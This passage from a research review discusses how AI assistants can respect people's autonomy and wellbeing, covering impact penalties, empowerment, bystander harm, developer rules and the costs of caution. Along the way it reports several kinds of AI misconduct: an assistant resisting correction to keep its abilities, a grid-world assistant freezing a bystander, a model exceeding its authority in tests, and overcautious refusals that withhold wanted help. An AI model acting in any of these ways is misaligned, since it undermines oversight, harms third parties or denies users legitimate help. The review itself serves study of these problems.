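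This penalty discourages any change in ability, even a beneficial one, whereas the penalty that follows from their theory lets gains offset losses. The theoretical penalty also has a weight of q/(1 − q), which depends on how soon the assistant expects to hear from the person. The weight is 1 if she is likely to speak within about two steps, but only 1/9 if it will take about ten.

A penalty that compares actions with doing nothing also offers little protection against harm from inaction. Early in the week, it discourages the calendar assistant from declining the dinner, because doing nothing would leave the dinner available. At the deadline, doing nothing also loses the dinner, so the penalty no longer discourages declining.

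These methods also carry a more serious risk, because they preserve the assistant's ability to achieve goals, not the person's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that, to keep that ability, an assistant might prevent people from correcting it. Their game rules this out by assuming that nothing the assistant does can stop the message from arriving.

### Correcting a robot in one step

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac made their stubborn block-building robot correctable by having it interpret the person's actions as deliberate signals. Their full guarantee applies to games in which each possible goal has its own signal and sending it leaves the person no worse off. The person and the robot then achieve the best possible result after a single signal, however wrong the robot was at the start. An algorithm can check whether a game meets these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals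 and actions.

The guarantee assumes a perfectly rational person, and this assumption matters most when the robot is most wrong. In the block example, the person is noisily rational, and a parameter β describes how consistently she picks the better option. At the level of robot noise in the paper's graphs, its formulas imply that a robot that gives her true goal a 20% chance will change its mind after one signal if β is about 3. If the robot gives her goal only a 1% chance, β must be about 270. Someone that consistent would pick the better of two options 94% of the time even if their values differed by only a hundredth of the value of one correctly placed block. The method therefore corrects moderate errors fairly easily, but correcting a robot that is nearly certain of the wrong goal takes either a superhumanly consistent person or more than one signal.

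### Learning over many rounds

When an assistant helps the same person repeatedly, it can also learn from results. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game. In each round, the person has a preference that only she can see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

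The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players that eventually achieve about 63% (1 − 1/e) of that best total. After T rounds, the average shortfall from this level shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree in advance on how the assistant will interpret sequences of her actions, the rate improves to T^(−1/2), and halving the shortfall takes only four times as many. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

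Several assumptions make this guarantee less reassuring for a real user. She must follow a learning algorithm too, and the assistant must see how much each round was worth to her, which is information developers struggle to obtain. Her preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. That excludes someone who comes to prefer quiet evenings because her assistant has been declining her invitations. The guarantee also concerns a total over many rounds, so an assistant could satisfy it and still make her miss a farewell dinner in the third week.

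### Increasing a person's influence

An assistant might avoid the problem of estimating values by helping people control what happens to them, whatever they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses this approach. It measures a person's empowerment by how much her actions influence her future situation, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(a; s⁺ | s)

This measures how much her action a in situation s reveals about a later situation s⁺. The assistant maximises its total over time, giving less weight to later steps.

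Suppose the calendar user is equally likely to accept or decline the dinner. If the assistant shows her the invitation and does what she chooses, the mutual information between her choice and the outcome is one bit. This falls to about 0.53 bits if the assistant misreads her reply 10% of the time, and to zero if it declines the invitation regardless of what she would have chosen. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore show her the invitation, without having to work out whether she wants to rest.

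The paper also proves that an assistant that increases empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward if they are noisily rational, can eventually reach any situation, and have goals spread evenly over all the possibilities. Because of the last condition, the guarantee is an average over many possible goals, so it means less for any one person, who doesn't have most of them. In experiments, the method beat earlier empowerment methods in grid worlds and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

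Giving people more influence can also fail to give them what they value. An exhausted person may want an assistant to make decisions for her, and handing each one back would increase her influence but make her week worse. The student who goes out before exams already has full control over her evenings, so more influence wouldn't reduce her regret.

Measuring a user's influence by what she usually does creates a less obvious problem. If she accepts only one dinner invitation in twenty, her choice carries about 0.29 bits instead of one. The assistant then places less value on preserving her option to accept, even though the dinner could be her last with a friend.

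### When one person gains influence and another loses it

Helping one person control a shared environment can take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the manager's colleagues can no longer arrange their own work. They define bystander disempowerment as

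D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(assistant)

J_B is the bystander's total empowerment over time. D_B is J_B when a reference assistant acts minus J_B when the trained assistant acts, so the bystander loses influence if D_B is positive.

Their main theorem describes how this happens. Suppose some actions increase the user's empowerment but reduce the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else. The theorem states that the bystander is worse off overall if

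ηδ > ε

The idea is sensible, but the proof seems to count some losses twice, because it adds up losses from separate moments when each loss already includes later consequences. An assistant that first did a bystander a large favour and then withheld a small additional favour at every step could satisfy the condition and still leave the bystander better off. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of the mechanism than as a test.

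The researchers then trained assistants in 400 randomly generated grids containing a user, a bystander and movable boxes. The assistants either maximised the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
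| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More powerful assistants didn't always do more harm. The choice of objective made no statistically significant difference for the two weaker kinds of assistant, but a large one for the two stronger kinds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements.

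The rates depend heavily on the reference assistant, which acted at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. The random assistant sometimes moved the box that blocked the way, while the trained assistant left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The paper counts this as disempowerment, but the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant, so it isn't harm if harm means being worse off than without the help. The percentages also measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much, and people get in each other's way more on a five-by-five grid than in most real places.

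One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In 106 further layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but no measurement can determine how much an assistant should give up for someone it doesn't serve. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

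### Developers' written rules

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents on model behavior both give users the final say over much of their own lives. An unofficial *Glossary* to Claude's constitution defines autonomy as respect for people's right to make informed decisions about matters within their own purview. Under the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant should similarly give users the information they need to decide for themselves.

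Anthropic leaves the balance between wellbeing and autonomy to the model's judgment. OpenAI describes harmful requests as a conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm, and wants its models to follow instructions from users and developers unless a request falls into one of several specified categories. A list of categories is more predictable but gives little guidance on ordinary cases, such as declining a dinner invitation. Judgment covers those cases, though it fails when the model misjudges the person.

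Anthropic relies largely on good interpretation to handle unrequested action. Under its constitution, Claude should respect standards that a user might never think to mention. OpenAI puts more emphasis on containing mistakes. *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a first draft whose defaults included asking clarifying questions when necessary and helping without overstepping. The October 2025 edition adds that an assistant can reduce the impact of its errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. Controlling side effects helps even when the assistant doesn't suspect it is wrong, unlike expressing uncertainty.

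OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The summary lists no change to the rules on side effects or informed decisions.

These documents state what the companies want but don't guarantee what the models do. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the constitution may not always match Claude's behaviour and doesn't fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still exceeded its authority in some runs of tests for overstepping. Neither company specifies how likely or how serious a mistake must be before the assistant should ask, so the model still has to estimate both.

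### Assistants that aim at long-term wellbeing

Most assistants learn from ratings that people give right after an answer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this teaches assistants to please users in the moment. They describe someone who repeatedly asks whether ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, so no rating of a single answer would reveal that, after several weeks of such answers, the person has put off an honest look at the relationship.

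One proposal is for developers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at the user's long-term wellbeing. The user would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the assistant disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why in terms of her stated goals, and she could overrule it. Developers would judge the mode partly by asking users days or weeks later about their regrets and progress.

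The obvious objection is paternalism, since someone has to decide what counts as wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues reply that the user opts in, sees the reasons and can override the advice or leave the mode. This answers much of the objection, because paternalism as the Stanford Encyclopedia defines it requires interference without consent, and here the user has agreed to the challenge and keeps the decision. Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings and labels can still steer people, and they want developers to audit these too.

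If a coach persuades equal shares of both kinds of student to stay in, it does more good than harm as long as more than one in seven of its users discount the future. This is the same threshold as for an assistant that cancels evenings out. But the second student can refuse a coach, and people who choose one are probably more likely than average to regret their habits.

The override is hard to design. If the first student can dismiss the coach with one tap, she may do so every time, for the same reason that she goes out. If she asks in advance for a coach that is hard to dismiss, it will help her more, but it will work against what she wants at the time. A delay of a few minutes might be a reasonable compromise if she chose it and can remove it on a calmer day.

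A wellbeing mode could also impose an average person's idea of a good life. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences already does this. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Learning each user's preferences would respect users' right to define their own values, but Gârbacea accepts that it could also trap people in their existing views or make them easier to manipulate. Gârbacea therefore wants fixed safety limits for everyone.

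Personalisation makes an assistant less likely to treat an unusual user as typical, but also more dependent on its estimate of her. If it learns from the first student's past choices, it will learn to plan more evenings out. Her stated goals and later regrets are better evidence of what she values, so the follow-up questions may matter more than the choice of role.

Nobody has yet shown that such a mode improves people's lives. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve. That is a reason to try something different, but it doesn't show that this proposal would work.

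### What caution costs

Every safeguard also prevents some help that people would have wanted. Suppose an assistant faces 1,000 decisions and is right about what the user wants in 95% of them. A good action adds 10 points of benefit, and asking a question subtracts 0.5. The table compares the total benefit when a mistake subtracts 2 points and when it subtracts 20.

| What the assistant does | Mistake costs 2 | Mistake costs 20 |
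|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 9,400 | 8,500 |
| Always asks, and she always answers correctly | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Always asks, but she ignores half the questions | 4,250 | 4,250 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

When mistakes are serious, asking gains 500 if she answers every question. If she ignores half of them and the assistant does nothing without an answer, more than half of the benefit is lost, and caution does far more damage than the errors it was meant to prevent. Acting after a day without a reply would recover much of this loss, but only where she could undo the action.

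Safeguards that block an action outright need a stronger justification because they can also block good actions, each of which would have brought a benefit of 10. If a bad action does harm of 20, blocking does more good than harm on average only when more than a third of the blocked actions would have been bad. If the harm is 2, that threshold rises to 83%.

The losses from caution may also fall on the people who need help most. Someone who is ill, overwhelmed or unable to use a keyboard may depend on the assistant to act without supervision, so she loses more under the same cautious rule than someone with time to answer a few questions and book dinner herself. An unnoticed mistake could also hurt her most. The right amount of caution for her therefore depends on what she chooses to risk, and a single setting for all users can't reflect that.

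Researchers know little about how often assistants withhold help that people wanted. Pei and colleagues' annotators rarely faulted an assistant for doing nothing, but they were judging help for invented people in staged situations. Tang and colleagues explain that ordinary use provides little evidence because users can reject a poor suggestion, but nobody records whether they needed help when the assistant stayed silent. An assistant that learns from users' reactions will tend to favour moments when people readily accept suggestions, and may keep overlooking people who would have benefited from help. Where a mistake would do little harm, developers could have the assistant offer help at a random sample of moments when it would otherwise have stayed silent, and measure how often people wanted it.
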